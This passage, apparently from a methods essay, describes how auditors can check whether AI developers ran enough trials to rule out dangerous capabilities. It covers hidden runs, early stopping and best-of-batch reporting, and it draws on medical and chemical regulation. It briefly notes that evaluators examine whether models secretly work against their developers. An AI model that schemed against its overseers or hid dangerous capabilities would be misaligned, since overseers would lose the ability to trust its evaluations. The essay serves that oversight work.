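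If OpenAI claimed that a later model was below the Critical threshold, the auditor would have to decide how many systems count as "many". One reasonable reading is that a model below the threshold breaks into fewer than 5 percent of hardened systems on a single attempt. Supporting that claim would take a failed attempt on each of 59 different systems, not 59 failed attempts on the same one.

### Unreported runs (step 6)

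With access to the logs, the auditor can compare the number of records with the number the test design should produce. If someone dropped a failed run, a record would be missing. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026), a study of cryptographic software, provides an example. Its design had 240 test cases, three software packages and three repetitions, which should give 2,160 records. The files contained exactly 2,160, with no gaps or duplicates. One package did not support some of the cases, so the study lists those 510 records separately and reports 1,650 passes in 1,650 possible runs.

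An AI developer's records are messy because staff start runs, fix bugs and start again. The auditor should list every run that reached the model, including runs on earlier versions, and ask why any are missing from the report. The list should come from records that the evaluation team doesn't control, such as job-scheduling logs or bills for computing time.

These checks are good at catching careless omissions, but a determined developer could still falsify its logs. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

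#### A hypothetical case with full logs

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model failed all 60 runs of an attack on one simulated network, and claims that the model's success rate on that network is below 5 percent. The claim is about a single task, so repeated runs of that task are the right trials. The upper bound on the success rate is 4.9 percent, and a model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail all 60 runs only 4.6 percent of the time. An auditor who had only the report would grade the claim as supported.

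The scheduling software shows that the developer launched 71 runs. Eight of the 11 missing runs crashed before the model did anything, so the auditor leaves them out. One ran out of time halfway, which counts as a failure. The model completed the attack in the other two, but an engineer removed them because a server had been set up wrongly.

If the fault did not make the attack easier, the two runs count as hits, and two hits in 63 runs give an upper bound of 9.7 percent. If the fault did make it easier, the auditor must remove every run with the faulty server, including those the model failed. If 20 of the 60 runs in the report used that server, 41 failures remain and the upper bound is 7.0 percent. The claim is unsupported either way, although the engineer may have acted in good faith.

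The auditor then runs a new test with 124 trials, which a model can pass with up to two hits. The model gets four. Its measured rate of 3.2 percent is below the threshold, but the upper bound of 7.2 percent is above it. The developer's claim may still be true, but the evidence doesn't support it because the upper bound is too high.

### What reruns can miss (step 7)

The most direct way to find evaluations that missed a dangerous capability is to rerun a sample of them with more trials. But an auditor who finds few misses may wrongly conclude that the original evaluations used enough trials.

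Suppose a developer tests a model for many capabilities, with five trials each. The model has 30 percent of these capabilities, and succeeds in 30 percent of trials on each one it has. It never succeeds on the rest. Five trials have a 17 percent chance of missing a capability the model has. But most clean results, meaning those with no successes, come from capabilities the model lacks, so only about 7 percent of clean results are wrong. If an auditor picks twenty clean results at random and reruns those evaluations thoroughly, one or two will turn out to be wrong on average, though there is about a one in four chance that none will.

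The table adds two other situations. In each, the developer ran five trials per capability and the auditor reruns twenty clean results.

| Capabilities present | Success rate if present | Clean results that are wrong | Found with 5 new trials each | Found with 59 new trials each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 7% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 5% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An auditor who repeats the developer's five trials finds about one wrong result in each of the first two rows, although wrong results are almost four times as common in the second, because a short rerun tends to miss the same rare capabilities as the original test. The third row has the fewest wrong results only because fewer capabilities are present. The developer's tests there are as short as in the first row and would miss as large a share of the capabilities that exist.

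The auditor's own sample is also small. If 20 thorough reruns of clean results find no errors, up to 14 percent of all clean results could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to below 5 percent takes 59 reruns with no errors. These estimates require a random sample, so if the auditor also rechecks the claims with the fewest trials or the gravest consequences, the auditor needs to tally those results separately.

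The evaluations that can't be rerun may be the ones that matter. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested whether coding agents' results would change under an offline policy. Of 312 results, 281 could be evaluated, and none changed. But 11 of the other 31 did not reproduce even without the offline policy. Counting those 11 as changed would raise the weighted rate to 3.9 percent, above the 3 percent the study was meant to detect. The study concludes that finding no changes among the 281 gives no assurance of safety.

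A rerun also repeats any flaw in the grading. In Khurdi's study, one task produced 58 damaging runs, and the test environment's checker passed 21 of them because it checked only the parts of the database that the task mentioned. Before running hundreds more trials, the auditor should read a sample of failed runs and test the grader on a few runs known to contain a hit.

### What the auditor needs

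The first five steps need little more than a spreadsheet and the developer's numbers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the information that developers give outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, developers only make assertions about their internal tests, such as that the results agree with the evaluator's findings. The middle tier includes sample sizes and confidence intervals, which are enough for step 4. The top tier includes full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. Step 6 needs at least top-tier information, plus the raw list of runs.

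To rerun an evaluation, the auditor needs the exact model version the developer tested, the same tools and token budget, and a copy without safeguards. An auditor who tests the public product instead may mistake a refusal for an inability, and query limits may make a large enough sample impossible. The auditor can count successes without the model's weights. But an auditor who has to send queries through the developer's interface can't easily rule out the manipulation that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one.

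Rerunning twenty evaluations with 59 trials each takes 1,180 runs. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the computing costs about $15,000 for short hacking challenges and $590,000 for full-length attacks on a simulated network. An auditor with less money could rerun fewer evaluations, but shouldn't cut the trials per evaluation, because fewer trials could miss rare capabilities.

Time may be a tighter limit. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an auditor could rerun automated tests in parallel if the tools already worked. Twenty business days would leave time to find and fix broken tools, but even that is too short to repeat a large study with human participants.

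### What outsiders get now

Outside evaluators' access improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October, a METR team began to receive access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

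OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to models, evaluation results and computing power for its own tests.

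That would be more than enough for a sample-size audit, but OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and all four claims that Apollo will examine are about whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims, and they could easily check trial counts as part of that work.

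Developers have not promised to let outsiders repeat their capability tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25 percent on third-party replication, because the company commits to replication only if its Safety Advisory Group requests it as part of a deeper assessment.

Even auditors with good access may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker terms. It was based only on the company's internal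 report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the access they had. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. For a sample-size audit, the auditor also needs the right to publish the number of runs launched, excluded and counted, and the number of hits, for every rule-out claim. The auditor should secure that right in writing before starting.

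## How to tell an incentive effect from a cost limit

A developer that runs ten trials when it needs 59 to support its claim may be trying to avoid finding a dangerous capability. It may also lack money or time, be following custom, or have already accepted that the model has the capability. The incentive effect is the difference between the number of trials the developer runs and the number it would run, at the same cost per trial, if it gained only from getting the right answer.

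Evaluations can have few trials for innocent reasons, such as limited resources. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cyber risks, ran each model only once "due to resource constraints". *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, repeated only 60 of its 155 cases because repeating them all for every agent would have taken many more runs. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), nine models attempted some of the tasks five times each, but Anthropic's Fable attempted them three times, possibly because it is expensive.

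Extra runs can also add too little precision to justify their cost. On the coding benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, repeats could narrow the uncertainty around a score by at most 23 percent, and by 14 percent for the median model. Habit can also explain a missing sample-size calculation. *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship* reviewed 112 animal studies of one class of diabetes drug and found that none contained such a calculation, regardless of funder.

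The table adapts Braganza's comparison of rival explanations for small samples to AI developers.

| Reason for few trials | Dangerous-capability evaluation compared with a sales benchmark of equal cost | Model close to the threshold | New penalty for inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result pays | Fewer trials | Fewer, or the minimum allowed | More trials |
| Expense | Same | Same or more | More, if the penalty outweighs the cost |
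| Haste | Same, if run in the same week | Same | Little change while deadlines stay the same |
| Habit | Same within a team | Same | Little change at first |
| Capability already conceded | Fewer | Fewer | No change |

No published audit appears to have applied any of the five tests below to AI developers. The predictions come from the model of the developer's payoff described earlier, and the evidence comes mostly from medicine.

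### Test 1: Benchmarks that sell a model and tests that hold it back

A high score on a coding benchmark attracts customers, while a high score on a bioweapons test can oblige the developer to add safeguards. If developers benefit from a low score on the bioweapons test, we would expect them to run fewer trials of it than of a coding benchmark that costs the same per trial.

The auditor pairs dangerous-capability evaluations with sales benchmarks that the same developer ran on the same model, matching them on tokens per run, human grading and date. For each pair, the auditor divides the number of trials on the dangerous-capability evaluation by the number on the sales benchmark. An average ratio well below one would support the incentive explanation. An average ratio of about one, with a narrow margin of error, would count against it, because developers would be running just as few trials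 when they had no reason to avoid a high score.

Convention can distort the comparison, because public benchmarks often have a usual number of repeats and private weapons tests don't. Developers follow the usual number so that customers can compare their scores with those of rivals. The auditor should also leave out capabilities that the developer has already conceded that the model has, and should group cybersecurity tests separately, since success on them may help to sell the model.

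A report may also list fewer runs than the developer carried out. A sales team gains little from averaging more runs, since they don't raise a model's true average, but it can raise the reported score by running a benchmark several times and publishing only the best result. The comparison therefore works best with logs that show every run.

### Test 2: Developers and evaluators with nothing to sell

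If developers stop early because they benefit from finding no dangerous capability, we would expect evaluators who gain nothing from a release to run more trials of the same test at the same cost. The best data would come from an evaluation that both a developer and a government institute ran on the same model.

The main difficulty is that organisations have different budgets. A government institute may have less computing power than a developer, so it could run fewer trials even if it cared more about the answer. The UK's AISI sells nothing, yet it cut its average from ten runs to five on easier hacking challenges. Outside evaluators also get less time with a model, and they may want to follow trends across many models instead of ruling out one capability. An auditor could compare the share of its evaluation budget that each organisation spends on repeats, but few publish their budgets.

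Brundage and colleagues point out that the British and American government institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. They attribute the weakness of internal evaluations to both misaligned incentives and developers' limited understanding of their own systems. Either cause could explain why a developer missed a problem that an institute found, so the auditor needs to compare how many trials each ran as well as what each found.

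The incentive explanation would be doubtful if developers ran at least as many trials as neutral evaluators with similar budgets on the same tests.

#### Sponsors' sample sizes in medicine

Medical researchers have often compared company-funded studies with other studies. The results don't support a general rule that companies prefer small samples.

| Type of study | Industry involved | No industry involvement |
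|---|---|---|
| Biomedical trials, at registration | Median 45 | Median 70 |
| Surgical trials, planned size | Median 180 | Median 98 |
| Trials of biologic drugs | Mean 2,188 | Mean 1,604 |
| Observational studies, mostly of safety | Median 507 | Median 80 |

Industry studies are smaller only in the top row, from *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*, perhaps partly because companies run many small early-stage trials. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* also found that 66 percent of industry trials in surgery recruited at several sites, compared with 21 percent of other surgical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that companies were the sole funders of 41 percent of the smallest third of trials, 58 percent of the middle third and 52 percent of the largest third.

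*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* describes the sample sizes of industry-funded trials and other trials as similar, given how widely they ranged. Yet 85 percent of the industry-funded trials reported a positive main result, compared with 67 percent of the others. A difference in average sample size therefore does not explain the gap.

Most of these trials tested whether a treatment works. A company wants such a trial to succeed, and a larger sample makes success more likely if the drug is effective. An AI developer that hopes for no hits is more like a company checking its own drug for side effects. The observational studies in the bottom row are closer to that case, since 72 percent of them aimed to assess safety. *Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention* reports that the industry-funded studies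 in this group were still about six times as large.

Both groups were still too small to find rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 60 percent chance that a study of 507 patients will include no cases, and a 92 percent chance for a study of 80. Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety* about studies that companies ran after their drugs went on sale. According to Fierce Biotech, there were 558 of these studies, with a median of 600 patients. A study of that size would miss the same side effect 55 percent of the time.

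Spelsberg and colleagues also suspect that high payments and strict confidentiality clauses influenced which side effects doctors reported. Their survey shows that the samples were too small to detect rare harms, but it doesn't show that the sponsors' interests were the cause, because it had no comparison group of independent studies. None of these comparisons controls for the cost per patient. An audit of AI developers should control for the equivalent, the cost per trial.

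### Test 3: Trial numbers near the threshold

A careful tester runs more trials as a model gets closer to the threshold, because a small gap is harder to measure. Suppose the threshold rate is 10 percent and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of showing that a safe model is below it. That takes about 46 trials if the model's true rate is 1 percent, 180 if it is 5 percent, and 1,300 if it is 8 percent.

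A developer that wants a clean result, meaning no successes, has the opposite incentive, which is to stop early. Braganza notes that economic pressure on sample size is strongest where profit falls steeply on either side of the most profitable size, and weak where the profit curve is flat. For a developer, adding an eleventh trial lowers the chance of a clean result by 3.5 percentage points if the model succeeds one time in ten. The reduction is only 0.05 points if the model succeeds half the time, because it will almost certainly have succeeded in the first ten trials, and 0.1 points if it succeeds one time in a thousand. The incentive to stop early should therefore be strongest for models that succeed about one time in ten, and nearly absent for those that succeed far more or far less often.

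To run this test, an auditor follows one evaluation through several generations of a developer's models and plots the number of trials against each model's distance from the threshold. The auditor must estimate that distance using separate evidence, such as an outside evaluator's score or the model's partial progress on longer tasks. If the auditor used the developer's own trials, a lucky clean result in a few trials would make the model look farther from the threshold than it was.

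Newer models usually cost more to run, which could reduce the number of trials just as the models approach the threshold. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and the new tests tend to be longer. Some developers may stop testing because they will apply the safeguards anyway. The auditor should compare only runs with the same token budget and exclude cases where the developer had already conceded that the model had the capability.

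If a developer runs more trials near the threshold, that would refute the incentive explanation for that developer. Running fewer trials there, when the cost per trial hasn't changed, would support it. If the number of trials stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because the developer could be acting out of habit or always running the minimum its policy allows.

### Test 4: Before and after a change in the rules

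When a rule penalizes inconclusive results, a developer with a safe model gains by running more trials. If it then runs more trials while prices and deadlines stay the same, it could have afforded them before, so its budget was not the limit. The increase would not show that the developer had wanted to miss a dangerous capability, because a developer that thought extra trials were not worth the money would react the same way.

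The US rule on heart risk from diabetes drugs is the clearest precedent. The FDA (2018) compared evidence on three drugs from before its 2008 guidance with evidence from the large heart trials that followed.

| Drug | Heart events in the original applications | Heart events in the later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 |

The number of events rose more than thirtyfold for each drug, but only part of the increase came from enrolling more people. The later trials lasted longer and recruited patients at much higher risk, while the original liraglutide trials had excluded patients with significant heart disease. The later trials also identified events through committee review instead of investigators' own reports. Finally, the comparison is between a company's application for approval and a dedicated safety trial, which would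 have had more events under any rule.

A later trial, SUSTAIN-6, is better evidence that companies chose their sample sizes to meet the rule. It tested semaglutide against the 1.8 bound before approval. Its design required at least 122 events, the number the earlier approximation gives for a 90 percent chance of passing with a harmless drug. A company that chose its sample size out of habit would have been unlikely to arrive at that number.

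A before-and-after comparison also needs a group that the rule does not affect. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. The median number of people exposed to a medicine before approval was about 1,900 in 2011 and generally below 900 from 2017, although the international guideline on the subject had not changed since 1995. Drugs for rare diseases and precisely targeted treatments, which need fewer patients, probably account for much of the fall. If a rule had been introduced in 2016, an auditor without a comparison group could have wrongly attributed the fall to it.

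Bouwman and colleagues' figures are also relevant to whether companies test only the minimum number of patients. The guideline asks for at least 1,000 patients in total when a drug is for long-term use against a disease that is not life-threatening. Among 154 drugs for long-term use against diseases that aren't rare, the median was 2,253 patients, and 89 drugs had at least 2,000. But companies also need patients to prove that a drug works, so we can't tell from these figures how many they would recruit for safety alone.

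A rule can also be loosened, as when the FDA dropped its bounds on heart risk. If companies ran large clinical trials only because of the rule, trials of drugs with no expected heart benefit should have become smaller since then. For AI, an auditor could compare how many trials Anthropic ran before and after February 2026, when it dropped its rule on inconclusive results, using other developers' trial numbers over the same months as a comparison. One change at one company is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic's models also became much more capable over the period.

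### Test 5: Stopping and starting again

Logs can show whether a developer chose the number of trials before or after seeing the results. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts. A batch of ten trials will be clean, with no successes, 35 percent of the time. If the developer can run three batches and report whichever it likes, at least one will be clean 72 percent of the time. If it has to pool all 30 trials, the result will be clean only 4 percent of the time.

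An auditor with the logs can take every evaluation that reached ten trials and check whether the developer stopped there. A developer limited by cost should stop at ten about as often when there has been a hit as when there has been none. Suppose the developer stopped 12 of the 15 evaluations that had no hits by then, but only 3 of the 15 that had at least one. If the decision to stop had nothing to do with the results, a difference this large in either direction would arise about 0.3 percent of the time.

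A team that reruns only hits may simply be checking surprising results for faults in the grader or the server, though it will then find only the faults that produced hits. To distinguish this from an incentive effect, the auditor can look at how the same team treats surprising scores on a benchmark that helps sell the model, such as coding. If the team reruns low coding scores and high weapons scores but accepts high coding scores and low weapons scores, incentives are the likelier cause. If it reruns any score far from what it expected, it is probably just being thorough.

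Equal stopping rates would count against an incentive effect if the published report included every batch. So would a plan that fixed the number of trials in advance, if the developer followed it. Khurdi did this in the study of database damage, setting 8 runs for most tasks and 16 or 32 for others, and never combined runs from different groups.

The auditor should examine excluded runs in the same way. If a developer launches 100 runs, gets 5 hits and excludes 8 runs, random exclusions would remove three or more of the hits only about 0.3 percent of the time. But exclusions are seldom random. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran an OpenAI model five times on each of 29 science tasks, and on four tasks, three of the five runs stopped early. If stops had been spread evenly across tasks, we would expect fewer than one task to have that many. The model may also do best on a task where runs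 often crash, so the auditor should shuffle exclusions within each task and see how often chance removes at least as many hits as the developer did.

#### When payoffs produce too many attempts

An incentive can also lead a developer to make far more attempts than it reports. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It analysed two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

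If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors above their true level. Singh and colleagues recommend banning companies from withdrawing scores and limiting the number of private versions. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models competed on the same site. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They also submitted private versions themselves to measure the advantage.

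The same method could produce a clean result. If a developer gave 27 versions of a model 29 trials each, and every version had a true success rate of 10 percent, there would be a 73 percent chance that at least one version had no hits, even though each test had enough trials on its own. McCaslin and colleagues cite the leaderboard case and warn that similar practices could arise in safety testing. The auditor needs to count the model versions tested as well as the trials.

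### How much data the tests need

An audit can be underpowered too. Trial numbers vary widely, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of trials has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the typical evaluation has ten trials, about two-thirds of evaluations then have between 4 and 27. For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs

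Evaluations per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / (ln r)²,

where r is the ratio between the two groups' typical trial numbers. To detect that one group runs half as many trials, the auditor needs about 33 evaluations in each group. Detecting a cut of a third takes about 96, and detecting a cut of three-quarters takes only about 9.

If one group ran half as many trials as the other, an audit with ten evaluations per group would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Failing to find a difference would therefore not show that incentives have no effect, just as ten clean trials do not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even with 33 evaluations per group and identical average trial counts, the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.62 to 1.62, so one group might still run 38 percent fewer trials.

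If the log trial counts of paired evaluations have a correlation of 0.5, matching reduces the sample the auditor needs from 33 evaluations per group to 17 pairs.

#### Why one developer's evaluations are not independent

All of these numbers are valid only if the evaluations are independent. Within a company, one team may choose a default number of runs for every biology test, and the company may shorten all of the tests to meet one release date. An auditor who finds forty evaluations with the same default of five runs has evidence about only one decision.

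Correlation between evaluations from the same organisation requires the same correction as repeated runs of a task. If each organisation supplies ten evaluations with a correlation of 0.5, comparing developers with neutral evaluators takes 182 evaluations per group instead of 33. That requires 19 organisations in each group, but METR's comparison of safety policies covered only twelve developers.

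Comparing sales benchmarks with dangerous-capability evaluations inside each company removes differences between companies, but not the defaults shared by a company's tests of the same kind. If every company had one default for each kind of test, twelve companies would supply only twelve pairs. With a standard deviation of 1 in the differences, the auditor would have about a 60 percent chance of detecting a halving of the number of trials. Studying one developer closely is still worthwhile, as long as the auditor does not apply the result to the whole industry.

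An auditor who runs all five tests at the 5 percent level has up to a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The auditor can avoid this problem by naming the main test in advance. Test 5 is the best choice if the auditor has logs, because it compares what the same team did after different results. Without logs, Test 1 is the most practical.

### Counting clean results

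*An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (Ioannidis and Trikalinos, 2007) proposes a way to check whether a set of studies reports too many significant results. Adding up the power of all the studies gives the expected number of significant results. If the studies report many more, something has inflated the count, such as unpublished failures or selective analysis. The paper found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large collections of clinical trials.

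For an audit, the count of interest is clean results:

1. Choose a set of evaluations without looking at their results, and record the number of trials, n, in each.
2. Estimate the model's success rate, p, on each evaluation from another source, such as an outsider's reruns.
3. Calculate (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean result, for each evaluation.
4. Add up these chances to get the expected number of clean results.
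5. Compare this with the number the developer reported, using a binomial test if the chances are equal.

Suppose a developer reports on 20 evaluations with ten trials each, and outside reruns put the model's success rate at 10 percent on all of them. About 7 of the evaluations should show no successes. The probability of 12 or more doing so by chance is about 2 percent, so an auditor could treat a count of 12 or more as a sign of selective reporting. If the developer had run three batches of trials for every evaluation and reported one with no successes whenever it could, this test would detect it 93 percent of the time. If the developer had done so on only 5 of the 20 evaluations, the test would detect it only about 10 percent of the time.

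Because there are so few studies on each question, Ioannidis and Trikalinos suggest applying their test across many collections of studies. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* did this by adding up the observed and expected counts from many collections. An auditor could likewise add up the counts for several models, though results for related models may not be independent.

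The test does not detect short evaluations, because running three trials instead of thirty raises the expected number of clean results as much as the actual number. More clean results than expected points to other problems, such as unreported batches, wrongly excluded hits, or elicitation weaker than the outsider's.

Mistakes about p can also create a false excess. Replication Index, a website about research statistics, warns that the original test may falsely suggest bias if it underestimates average power, which is a particular risk when the studies differ widely. Suppose the model never succeeds on half of the 20 evaluations and succeeds 20 percent of the time on the others, so its average success rate is 10 percent. An honest developer would get about 11 clean results. An auditor who used the average rate for every evaluation would expect 7, and would wrongly find an excess 29 percent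 of the time.

Chemical regulation offers cruder versions of this comparison. *Credibility of Scientists* (Sass, 2006) describes an analysis of studies on whether atrazine, a weedkiller, causes mutations. All the studies that companies had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were negative, but not all the published ones were. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* notes that the EPA saw a similar pattern for paraquat, another weedkiller, with industry-sponsored studies of Parkinson's disease mostly finding no effect. These contrasts are suspicious, but journals prefer positive findings, so the published studies may overstate the harm while the companies' studies understate it. Sass also worked for an environmental campaign group. An auditor could avoid the bias in the literature by estimating p from reruns and publishing the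 estimate whatever the outcome.

### How to pass the audit without testing better

Once an audit counts trials, a developer can increase the count without learning more about the model. The easiest ways are to repeat a few tasks or to add tasks too hard for any current model. Either would produce many trials that show no dangerous capability, but little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

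Shorter runs are harder to spot than fewer runs. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on simulated networks when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. At a constant price per token, six runs of that length cost about as much as 59 runs of 10 million. If a model succeeded on 30 percent of the long runs but only 1 percent of the short ones, the six long runs would have an 88 percent chance of revealing the capability, and the 59 short runs a 45 percent chance. An auditor who compared only the number of runs would therefore favor the test more likely to miss the capability.

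Weak prompts and missing tools have the same effect. The auditor can check for them by comparing the tools and token budget in the dangerous-capability evaluation with those the developer used on the benchmarks it cites to sell the model. A developer that gave its model 100 million tokens to reach a record coding score would find it hard to justify giving it only 10 million on a hacking test.

A developer could also inflate its sample size by redefining a trial. If it counted each hour of a 12-hour run as a separate trial, five failed runs would become 60 failed trials, which would appear to rule out a 5 percent success rate. The auditor should insist that each trial start afresh.

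In the long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, critics doubted that studies meeting a formal standard could have detected harm. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects that regulators declared the chemical safe based mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed official laboratory rules. Critics quoted in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards of exposure* blamed "insensitive, out-of-date protocols". That review calls their explanation naive, because university laboratories have different aims and usually have to work with few animals.

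Critics said the breed of rat used responded too weakly to oestrogen-like chemicals. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* replied that a US government programme had detected effects from such chemicals in the same breed. Critics also complained that in a mouse study, the animals meant to prove that the test worked had received a very high dose of oestrogen. Detecting an effect at that dose would not show that the test could detect the effect of a small one.

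The same objection would apply to a developer that checked its procedure on a model known to succeed every time. A better control is a model that succeeds at about the threshold rate. If that rate is 5 percent, the developer would need to run 59 trials on the control to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.
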